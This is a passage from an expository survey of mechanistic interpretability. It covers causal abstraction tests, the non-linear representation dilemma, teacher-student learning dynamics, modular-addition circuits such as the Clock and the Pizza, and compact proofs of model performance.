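Most descriptions of trained networks will fail some of these tests, so researchers need to measure how badly they fail. *Causal Abstraction* turns the exact requirement into a score using a distance between what the network does and what the description predicts, a probability distribution over the interventions to try, and a statistic that summarizes the distances.

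The choice of statistic can matter a lot. One of the paper's examples amounts to predicting the last digit of a sum by adding the last digits of the two numbers, without subtracting 10 when the result is 10 or more. This correctly gives 7 for 12 + 25, but for 17 + 25 it gives 12 instead of 2. The error is 10 in 45% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the average error is 4.5 while the maximum is 10.

Beckers and colleagues, in a 2019 paper on approximate abstraction, used the maximum error across interventions. Later work often assigns probabilities to the interventions and averages the error. Interchange intervention accuracy is one minus such an average, with each mismatch counted as 1 and each match as 0. The maximum is better suited to safety questions but harder to measure, because nobody can try every intervention on a large network. The largest error found is therefore only a lower bound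 on the true maximum.

Accuracy also needs a baseline. If a task has two equally common answers, a description unrelated to the network will still agree with it on about half of the swaps.

Researchers usually start with a description and then test it, but Asiaee uses the same framework to search for one. The method scores each neuron by estimating how much the loss would rise if that neuron were replaced by a constant or by a weighted sum of the neurons that stay. It removes the neurons with the lowest scores, and interchange interventions then test the smaller network. A simpler approach is to remove the neurons whose activations vary least, but the rescaling symmetry described earlier can make a neuron's variance a hundred times larger without changing what the network computes. Asiaee's score stays reliable under such rescaling. The method's variables are still single neurons, so they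 may have no clear names, and the tests cover interventions only on the neurons that remain.

### When the map does the work

Every test so far depends on the map between activations and variables, and researchers often train this map to pass the test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, so the test can't distinguish between these algorithms.

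The adding network illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer. The activations then identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute a + b from them and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates usually describe a combination that no input produces. The map has to turn them back into activations, and since no input constrains the result, it can produce activations from which the later layers output the right answer. The map is then doing the addition, and the network only has to have a distinct code for every input and, for every possible answer, some activations that lead to it.

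These two requirements are among the theorem's five assumptions. The others are that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, that the steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that some of the assumptions can fail in real networks but consider them reasonable in practice.

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, so the paper also tests whether training can find one. The first test used a small network for a numerical version of the shapes task. With linear maps (rotations and reflections of the activation space), the two equality variables were easy to find in the early layers but much harder to find in the third, which could suggest that the network had moved on to another stage of the computation by then. With a more flexible, non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so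 the apparent stages depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Using non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training.

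One algorithm, which copies the first input and then computes the answer directly, failed on the small network, scoring around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm. That fits the theorem, but it also means the result for unlimited maps doesn't automatically apply to the limited ones people train.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. However, Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks seem to encode some concepts non-linearly.

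*Causal Abstraction* disagrees, warning that a linear-only framework could rule out meaningful structure. It would let experiments decide which units to use, so that a bad choice can be refuted. That is a reasonable ideal, but an experiment can't refute a choice if the map is flexible enough to make any choice pass.

Another reply is to test whether the map generalizes. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of "extreme overfitting". Their trained maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. This suggests that the maps had learned to handle particular names rather than finding a general variable for who gives and who receives. Testing on new sentences is therefore not enough if all the names in them are familiar.

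The same problem came up in an earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from activations. A powerful probe can learn the property by itself, even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers tried controlling for how much a probe can memorize and measuring its complexity alongside its accuracy, but they never agreed on the right balance between complexity and accuracy.

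### Several descriptions of one network

Even when the map is simple, more than one description can pass the test. Suppose a network stores a, b and c in three separate neurons and adds them all in a single step. If we rotate the activation space so that a + b has its own direction, the swap from the table gives 12, as predicted. We could also give b + c its own direction. The source value of b + c is 8, so the prediction is 1 + 8 = 9, and the network outputs 9. For a + c, the prediction and the output are both 13. Every possible swap works for all three sums, although the network never computes any of them as a separate step.

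Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if both use the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

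In one study, researchers first searched a network for circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network. They found many that did so perfectly, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate variables. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect interchange accuracy, each at several places in it.

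XOR has only four inputs, so there are only 16 ways to pair a base with a source, and so few tests can't rule out many descriptions. A richer task would rule out more, but more data won't always single out one description. The adding network passes the tests for all three partial sums, however many numbers we try.

How much this matters depends on what the description is for. Méloux and colleagues say one could take a pragmatic view and ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. They also discuss stricter criteria for those who think real understanding requires a unique explanation, and mention a framework that requires several kinds of evidence together.

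A claim of closure fits the pragmatic view because it says that some set of variables is enough, without ruling out other sets. In the adding network, the output can be calculated from a + b and c, or from a and b + c. Both pairs merge variables from the finer description a, b and c. The tests don't support the further claim that the network first computes a + b. Two descriptions that agree on the tested inputs may also make different predictions on other inputs, which is another reason to state the range of inputs.

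### What to require of the map

The map φ may need to be large, as in the pedestrian example, but the network itself has to compute the variable. The layers before the point of measurement can be as large as necessary, but the map that researchers add must be too simple to compute the variable without those layers.

Researchers can check this by testing the same kind of map on an untrained network. If it scores just as well there, the score is little evidence of what the trained network has learned. By this standard, the eight-layer maps in the Pythia experiment are uninformative, while the linear maps provide some evidence. It is therefore sensible to start with a linear map, although its failure doesn't rule out a closed description. If researchers then try a more flexible map, they should report its complexity along with its accuracy and repeat the check on the untrained network.

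A test should also limit how much of a layer each variable can occupy. In the small network that Sutter and colleagues studied, accuracy rose with the number of dimensions assigned to each variable, which went up to 8 out of 16. That many dimensions can encode much more than the variable's name suggests, just as the units for "x is at least as large as y" also encoded the size of the difference. Scrubbing can expose this because it swaps in activations from other inputs that share the named variable's value.

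Finally, the map has to work for values it was not trained on, such as new names or numbers. A claim of closure that meets these conditions might be that, on a stated range of inputs, linear maps can read twenty named variables from a layer, and the variables' values there predict their values at the next layer to within 5%, even after swaps and scrambling. The same procedure would also have to fail on the untrained network.

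## Student and teacher networks: training described by a few averages

For one kind of training problem, researchers can prove closure instead of testing for it. A student network starts with random weights and learns to imitate a teacher network, which has fixed weights and supplies the right answer to every input. Each input is a list of N independent random numbers from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and no input appears twice. After each example, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the student's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that example.

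The fine state is the student's weights, and time is the number of examples. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) showed that when N is large, a few averages over the weights obey closed equations that predict the whole course of training.

### A student that only adds

In the simplest version, both networks just compute a weighted sum. If the student has weights w and the teacher has weights B, their outputs for an input x are

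s = w·x/√N and t = B·x/√N.

Physicists call the relevant averages overlaps:

R = w·B/N, Q = w·w/N, T = B·B/N.

R measures how far the student's weights extend in the teacher's direction. Q measures the size of the student's weights, and T measures the size of the teacher's, which stay fixed. Over random inputs, the student's output s and the teacher's output t have simple averages: t² averages to T, st to R and s² to Q. The error E is the average of half the squared difference between the outputs, so it equals (T − 2R + Q)/2.

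With a learning rate of η, one step of SGD changes the student's weights from w to

w + η(t − s)x/√N.

Multiplying the new weights by B and dividing by N shows that R has grown by η(t − s)t/N. The average of (t − s)t is T − R. If we measure time as α = examples/N, so that N examples make up one unit, we get

dR/dα = η(T − R).

The new value of Q contains two extra terms. One is 2η(t − s)s/N, which averages 2η(R − Q)/N. The other is η²(t − s)²/N multiplied by x·x/N, which is close to 1 when N is large. Together they give

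dQ/dα = 2η(R − Q) + η²(T − 2R + Q).

The right-hand sides contain only R, Q and the constant T, so the description is closed. It has two changing variables, however many weights the student has. The error changes at half the rate of Q minus the rate of R, which gives

dE/dα = −η(T − R) + η(R − Q) + η²E = −η(2 − η)E.

The error is thus a closed variable by itself, and it shrinks by a constant factor in each unit of time. At η = 0.5, it falls to e⁻³, or about 5%, of its starting value by α = 4, which is 4,000 examples for a network with 1,000 inputs. Learning is fastest at η = 1 and stops at η = 2, where the corrections overshoot so far that the error no longer shrinks.

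The description closes because these Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so rotating the student and the teacher together doesn't change the probabilities of what happens next. If two students have the same R and Q, some rotation turns one into the other and leaves the teacher in place. The two students therefore have the same probabilities for their next R and Q, which is the strong lumpability condition from the three-state chain. This holds for every N. A large N is needed only to make the changes in R and Q predictable, by averaging out the randomness of single examples.

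### Inputs with a preferred direction

Real inputs are not this symmetric. Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to have similar brightness, for instance, and some pixels vary more than others. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The average of st is now w·ΣB/N, which is no longer R. If we define R_k = w·ΣᵏB/N and T_k = B·ΣᵏB/N, the same derivation gives

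dR_k/dα = η(T_(k+1) − R_(k+1)).

R₀, the old R, now depends on R₁, which depends on R₂, and so on, with each overlap containing a higher power of Σ than the one before.

Suppose half of the inputs have variance 1.5, the other half have variance 0.5, and all of the teacher's weights are 1. Anna's student has weights of 0.5 on the high-variance inputs and 0 on the low-variance ones, and Ben's has the reverse. Both students have R₀ = 0.25 and Q = 0.125. But R₁ is 0.375 for Anna's student and 0.125 for Ben's, so R₀ grows at a rate of 0.625η for hers and 0.875η for his. Someone who cuts the list off after R₀ has to guess R₁. Guessing that it equals R₀ predicts a rate of 0.75η, which is wrong by 0.125η for both students.

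The alternative is to extend the list. In this example, Σ² = 2Σ − 0.75I, where I is the identity matrix, so R₂ = 2R₁ − 0.75R₀ and the equations for R₀ and R₁ close. Yoshida and Okada (2020) derived the general rule in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*. The list closes once it has as many versions of each overlap as Σ has distinct eigenvalues (the variances along its principal directions), including for networks with hidden units. This is manageable when Σ has two or three distinct eigenvalues, but for 784-pixel images it can have hundreds.

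In *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023) track separate overlaps for every principal direction. Their equations predict the error of large models well and are efficient to solve numerically. For a linear student, however, this means two changing variables per direction, twice as many variables as weights. Grouping directions with similar eigenvalues would reduce the number of variables but introduce some closure error.

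### Hidden units

Saad and Solla's own result is for students with a hidden layer of K units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it through an S-shaped function, and the network's output is the sum of the results. The teacher has M such units. Every pair of units has an overlap, and so does each unit with itself. A student with three units and a teacher with three therefore have 15 overlaps that change during training, nine between student and teacher units and six among the student's own.

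These equations close because an input affects the training step almost entirely through the K + M weighted sums. With Gaussian inputs, the sums are jointly Gaussian. The overlaps are their variances and covariances, so the overlaps determine every average in the equations.

When Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student and three teacher units, the error first fell and then stayed nearly constant for a long time. On this plateau, each student unit resembled all three teacher units equally. Differences between some overlaps, initially no larger than 10⁻¹², slowly grew until each student unit began to match a different teacher unit, a process called specialization. The error then fell towards zero. So even an exactly closed description can greatly amplify small errors, since a tiny error in the starting overlaps changes when the plateau ends.

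Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* that the expected distance between the actual and predicted overlaps is at most C/√N, where N is the number of inputs to the network and C depends on the length of training. The proof requires a new example at each training step, uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, a smooth and bounded activation function, and a fixed number of hidden units. In simulations with 784 inputs, single training runs matched the predictions closely.

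Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) give a more general theory in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*. They call a set of summary statistics "asymptotically closable" if, as the dimension grows, the statistics alone determine both their average change and the size of their random fluctuations. The largest closure error over any bounded range of the statistics, not just the average one, has to shrink to zero. Their theorem then gives closed equations for the statistics, sometimes with a random term. If the learning rate is small enough, these equations describe a smooth descent on the average error. When the learning rate is at a critical size, the equations gain a correction, which is the η² term in the linear example.

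They needed 22 statistics for one of their tasks, a version of XOR with noisy clusters of points. From random starting weights, a small two-layer network has a 29/32 probability of ending up with a classifier that makes substantial errors. Widening the network reduces this probability towards zero. For problems where the right statistics aren't obvious, they suggest starting with a quantity of interest, such as the error, and adding whatever its rate of change depends on until the set closes.

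Reusing examples makes closure harder because the student's weights then depend on the particular examples it has seen. Heimel and Coolen (2001), in *Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, obtained exact closed equations for this case, but they had to add two functions of time. One measures how similar the student is to its earlier states, and the other measures how a small disturbance at one time affects it later. The description therefore has to include the student's past as well as its present overlaps.

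### Very wide networks

The number of overlaps grows with the square of the width. A student with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units has 30,000 weights but 44,850 overlaps between different student units, so the coarse description has more variables than the network has weights.

One solution is to track how weights are distributed across neurons instead of tracking each neuron. In the mean-field limit, the hidden layer is infinitely wide and the network's output is an average over its neurons. The change in a neuron's weights depends only on those weights and the output, which in turn depends only on the distribution. The distribution therefore determines how it will change, much as the count of molecules did in the gas model. This limit includes networks that learn features, but a distribution over neurons with 1,000 inputs each is not a short list of numbers. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026),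 in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, note that it is hard to analyse without extra structure.

With a different scaling of the weights, infinitely wide networks become "lazy", meaning that their weights barely move during training. The effect that training on one example has on the output for another then stays constant, so the outputs on the training examples form a closed set of variables. But the network learns no new features in this limit, which makes the limit a poor model for interpretability.

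Another approach, dynamical mean-field theory, does allow features to change. Its description is closed but has far too many numbers for anyone to read. Its variables are tables that compare the network's internal values for every pair of training examples at every pair of training times. With 1,000 examples and 100 time steps, each table has about five billion distinct entries.

Recent work has concentrated on networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, a setting closer to practice. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) replaces the full set of overlaps with three sums. These give accurate results until slightly after specialization starts, but not deep into the specialized phase. The calculation is for networks in equilibrium at a given amount of data, so it doesn't show that the three sums are closed during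 SGD.

Zhou and colleagues do follow SGD. They found that, early in training, the many overlaps between student and teacher neurons look like random draws from a bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and width. It is then enough to track the sum of the overlaps and the sum of their squares, each calculated between student and teacher and within the student. The closed equations for the squares rest on the assumption that the overlaps stay jointly Gaussian, which Zhou and colleagues support with simulations but don't prove. In networks with 400 hidden neurons and 100 inputs, the equations predicted the error accurately until specialization began.

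After that, the closure fails because individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons, and their overlaps no longer fit the bell curve. Zhou and colleagues can estimate when this happens, but they found no small closed set of variables that describes the transition. A description with five variables works if every student neuron starts out slightly aligned with its own teacher neuron, but that assumes the outcome of the transition. In this model, the simple averages stop being enough just as single neurons start to have identifiable roles. One set of coarse variables may therefore not cover both the early, collective part of learning and the features that come out of it.

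Detail outside the usual averages can also affect test error. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) splits each student neuron's weights into a part along the teacher's directions and a remainder. Demir and Doğan found that training creates structure in the remainder, even though it carries no information about the right answer. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, the largest eigenvalue of the remainder's overlap matrix reached about 63, compared with an upper edge of 4 for the initial noise. Keeping the remainder's directions fixed during training gave a lower test error than letting them change.

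### Finished networks and concepts

These results give a closed description of how a network learns, not of what the trained network computes. Describing that computation requires variables whose values can change with the input, but an overlap has the same value for every input.

The overlaps predict how large a student's errors are on average but not which inputs cause the largest ones. For example, if the linear student starts with weights of zero and T = 1, then at η = 0.5 and α = 4 it has R ≈ 0.86, Q ≈ 0.78 and an average error of about 0.025. Many students share these values but differ in the direction of the small part of their weights that doesn't point along the teacher, so they give different answers to the same input.

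The overlaps are also statistics, not concepts. They are easy to describe, as in "how closely student unit 2 resembles teacher unit 3", but the description only helps someone who already understands the teacher. If teacher unit 3 detected French text, a high overlap would be good evidence that student unit 2 does too. But in most of these models, the teacher's weights are random or chosen for convenience, and its units don't stand for anything. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares theories of this kind to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and predicts that the two will help each other.

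A language model trained on text has no teacher network whose weights researchers could compare with its own, so they can't calculate R. Zhou and colleagues consider it an open challenge to recognize the stages of learning from a network's representations and responses alone.

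## Modular addition: a small network understood almost completely

In small networks trained on modular addition, researchers have found variables that, unlike the overlaps, describe what the finished network computes. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 10 + 5 is 3 modulo 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. Its input is the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and its output is a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. Four attention heads move information from the two numbers to the equals sign, where an MLP layer of 512 neurons processes it. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised these quickly but did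 badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

### Addition by rotation

The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle A = 2πka/p, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. The number b has the angle B in the same way. Adding the numbers now means adding the angles, which the network can do with products:

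cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

A similar identity compares the sum with each candidate answer c. The score for c is a weighted sum, over a few frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so the right answer is 1. At k = 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first identity gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 for the cosine of the combined angle, which is also the cosine for the number 1. The candidates then get these scores:

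| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to pick out 1, but only by a margin of 0.38. Adding the second frequency raises the margin to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at k = 1 score low at k = 2. The second frequency matters more when p is larger. With p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

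### What the tests found

The trained network uses five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A closed description therefore has ten variables after the MLP layer, a cosine and a sine of the combined angle for each frequency. Each variable is a weighted sum of neuron activations. Nanda and colleagues took the weights from the matrix that turns the network's neurons into scores, so they didn't have to train a map that might have done the addition itself. The predicted cosines and sines explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the ten weighted sums. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

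They then changed the network and measured its loss, which was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ before any change.

| Change | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
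| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Without everything else, it does slightly better than before. The closure error thus depends on the measure. In variance it is about 5%, but none of the network's ability to add is in that 5%. (Strictly, the improvement means the description fits a slightly cleaner network than the real one. An account of the real network's small mistakes would need the leftover part.)

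These tests mostly remove or replace parts of the computation, so they are closer to causal scrubbing than to interchange interventions. Swapping the ten values between two runs would be a stricter test.

The five frequencies are particular to this network. Four others that started from different random weights used three or four frequencies each, and removing those raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights. Changing the learning rule can also make networks depend on more frequencies than usual, as *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports from experiments with p = 31.

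The variables became approximately closed only late in training. Nanda and colleagues found that the network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes and built the rotation algorithm over the next 8,000. During that time it still failed on new pairs, although it did better on them when the researchers deleted everything except the five frequencies. The right variables were already there, but the memorised answers interfered with them. Grokking happened when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution.

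### The Clock and the Pizza

Using p = 59, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can solve the task differently. They called the rotation algorithm the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that it averages the two inputs, the network learned another algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle. The direction of the midpoint is halfway between the two angles, so doubling it gives the angle of a + b. The midpoint is close to the centre when a and b are nearly opposite each other, and its direction is then hard to read. This adds a factor to the score:

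|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

With p = 7, the pairs (4, 4) and (2, 6) both add up to 1 modulo 7. At frequency k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for either pair. The Pizza gives it 1 for (4, 4) but only 0.22 for (2, 6), which leaves little margin over the wrong answers. At k = 2, the Pizza's score for (2, 6) is 0.90, so a second frequency can make up for a low score at the first.

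A Pizza network's scores depend on a − b as well as a + b, so the angle of a + b alone isn't a closed description of them. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, whereas a Clock network with three circles got every pair right.

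*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) proposes a measure that shows the same difference. It is the share of the variation in a network's internal features that depends only on a + b. The share is 100% for the Clock's cosine of the combined angle. For the Pizza's version, which includes the extra factor, it is about 81% (8/π²) when p is large.

The algorithm a network learns depends on its width and on how much its attention can vary with the input. Some networks seem to combine the two algorithms, and others may use neither. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly had embeddings that passed a test for being circular. Among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% passed. The test was strict, so a network could fail it and still compute mostly with circles. But some of the networks that failed arranged the numbers along a line or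 a three-dimensional curve, and the paper leaves their algorithms for later work. The near-complete understanding therefore applies only to some of the networks that can do modular addition.

### One description for both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, which they base on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets have only 10 in common.

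A prime such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors, but the frequencies can play a similar role. In the table for p = 7, the candidates with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, and 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2. Only 1 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. Their members are close together when counted round the circle in steps whose size depends on the frequency.

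They also prove that a network needs few frequencies. For p = 113, four frequencies chosen at random have at least a one-half probability of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.4 over every other answer. For p = 1,000,000, twelve have at least that probability of giving it a lead of more than 1.2. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of p, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding. Those networks learned all the frequencies, and the authors don't know why.

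They tested the description by replacing neurons with simple sine waves in networks of one to four layers. Networks without attention kept 100% accuracy even when every neuron was replaced. In the later layers of transformers, the replacements also had to include sine waves in a + b.

The approximate cosets describe more networks, so they seem to be a better theory of what the networks have in common, but they seem to be a worse closed description of any one network. The pairs (4, 4) and (2, 6) have the same sum and so belong to the same approximate cosets, yet a Pizza network gives them different scores. Knowing the cosets is enough to predict the final answer, but so is knowing that the network outputs a + b, which is true of every network that solves the task and doesn't explain how any of them works. The replacement tests used a separate wave for each neuron, with its own frequency and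 phase, so they directly support a detailed description of each network and only indirectly support the template that these descriptions share.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Removing parts of a network shows how it behaves only on the inputs tested, while a proof can cover all inputs. A good explanation of the network should make the proof shorter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs, which turns an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The explanation scores well if the program needs little computation and the guaranteed minimum is close to the true accuracy.

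Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a related small task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees.

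| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network, but it has to cover all 16.8 million inputs. The second needs about four million times less computation, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on the order of the numbers hardly mattering, and on it being enough, for this type of network, to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The third proof needs 16 times less computation than the second, but the accuracy it guarantees is far below the true accuracy.

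The guarantee drops because the proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. A proof's bound on the closure error may be much too high, but it is never too low, whereas the largest error that interventions find can be.

A loose guarantee doesn't always mean the explanation is poor. One technique in the third proof bounds a sum more carefully when one part of it barely changes. Without that technique, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. Still, more faithful explanations tended to give better guarantees. Some of the proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of the number it looks at. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were higher for networks where this was closer to true.

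### Small errors without a pattern

The most serious obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A product of four matrices determines how much the head attends to each number. The product's component for size is about 620 times as strong as the next largest, so ignoring the rest introduces little error. But multiplying the matrices takes a lot of computation, so a shorter proof would simplify each one first. When the researchers did this and assumed the worst about how the four small errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

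As a simplified example of how this happens, suppose each of four matrices multiplies one main direction by 10 and everything else by at most 1. If the main directions line up exactly from one matrix to the next, the product has a main part of 10,000 and a remainder of at most 1. Someone who doesn't know they line up has to allow for the remainder in one matrix feeding into the main direction of the next, so their bound on the total error is 11⁴ − 10⁴ = 4,641.

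Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could have a very small closure error that nobody could prove is small without doing nearly as much computation as the network does. The problem would presumably get worse with depth, because the general bound on errors from layer to layer also assumes the worst case at every step. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst possible ones, which would be a real concession for safety.

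In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to Pizza networks with p = 59. Earlier work had identified the variables that enter and leave the MLP layer, but the only way to check the step between them was to run every input. They explain this step as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose position depends on the neuron's phase (how far its wave is shifted). The phases are spread almost evenly around the circle. The exact area under the curve is ⅔ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is the score the network needs apart from the Pizza's extra factor.

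This also explains why ten variables can stand in for 512 neurons. The error comes from having finitely many rectangles, and Yip and colleagues can bound it without checking all 3,481 pairs, using computation that grows with the number of neurons plus p. Their standard for success was modest, requiring only that the guaranteed error be smaller than the quantity the neurons estimate. They also found that Pizza networks use extra waves at twice the main frequencies to compensate when a and b are nearly opposite. This makes the networks' scores look more like the Clock's and blurs the boundary between the two algorithms.

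### A task with names ready for its variables

Several features of modular addition made a closed description likely. The task is symmetric, because adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged. Sines and cosines suit this symmetry, since adding 1 to a number rotates its point on the circle. The network was trained only on this task, and weight decay penalized using spare capacity for anything else. It had one layer, so errors had few chances to grow. Its output was the candidate with the highest score, so small errors in the scores didn't change the answer. Researchers could check a description on every possible input. A language model has none of these features. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits.

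The variables had names only because mathematicians had already studied circles, frequencies and remainders. Modular multiplication shows how much interpretation depends on knowing the right mathematics. In 2024, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* reported that networks trained to multiply use all the frequencies about equally, but didn't give a full interpretation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the frequencies seemed equally used because the analysis relied on the wrong kind of frequency. The right kind comes from writing numbers as powers, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, their product is 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network uses a few frequencies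 and multiplies by adding angles.

There is less agreement about networks that learn to combine permutations (ways of reordering a list). *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the Fourier method is specific to modular addition, and extends the approach to other operations by treating each one as a matrix. But McCracken and colleagues recount that other researchers studied permutation networks trained under identical conditions and found that they use cosets instead. Both explanations rely on group theory, so someone who didn't know the subject probably wouldn't have found either.

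## Belief states: variables predicted from the source of the data

For some kinds of data, researchers can derive the variables from the process that produced the data and then look for them in the network. With modular addition the order was reversed, and they found waves inside the network before recognising the mathematics behind them.

The derivation, like the ε-machine, comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future as well as possible. Suppose the data come from a hidden Markov model, which moves through hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. Even an observer who knows the model exactly can't be sure which state it is in, and can only assign each state a probability. This list of probabilities, called the belief state, contains all the information in the past tokens that helps predict future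 ones.

### One update

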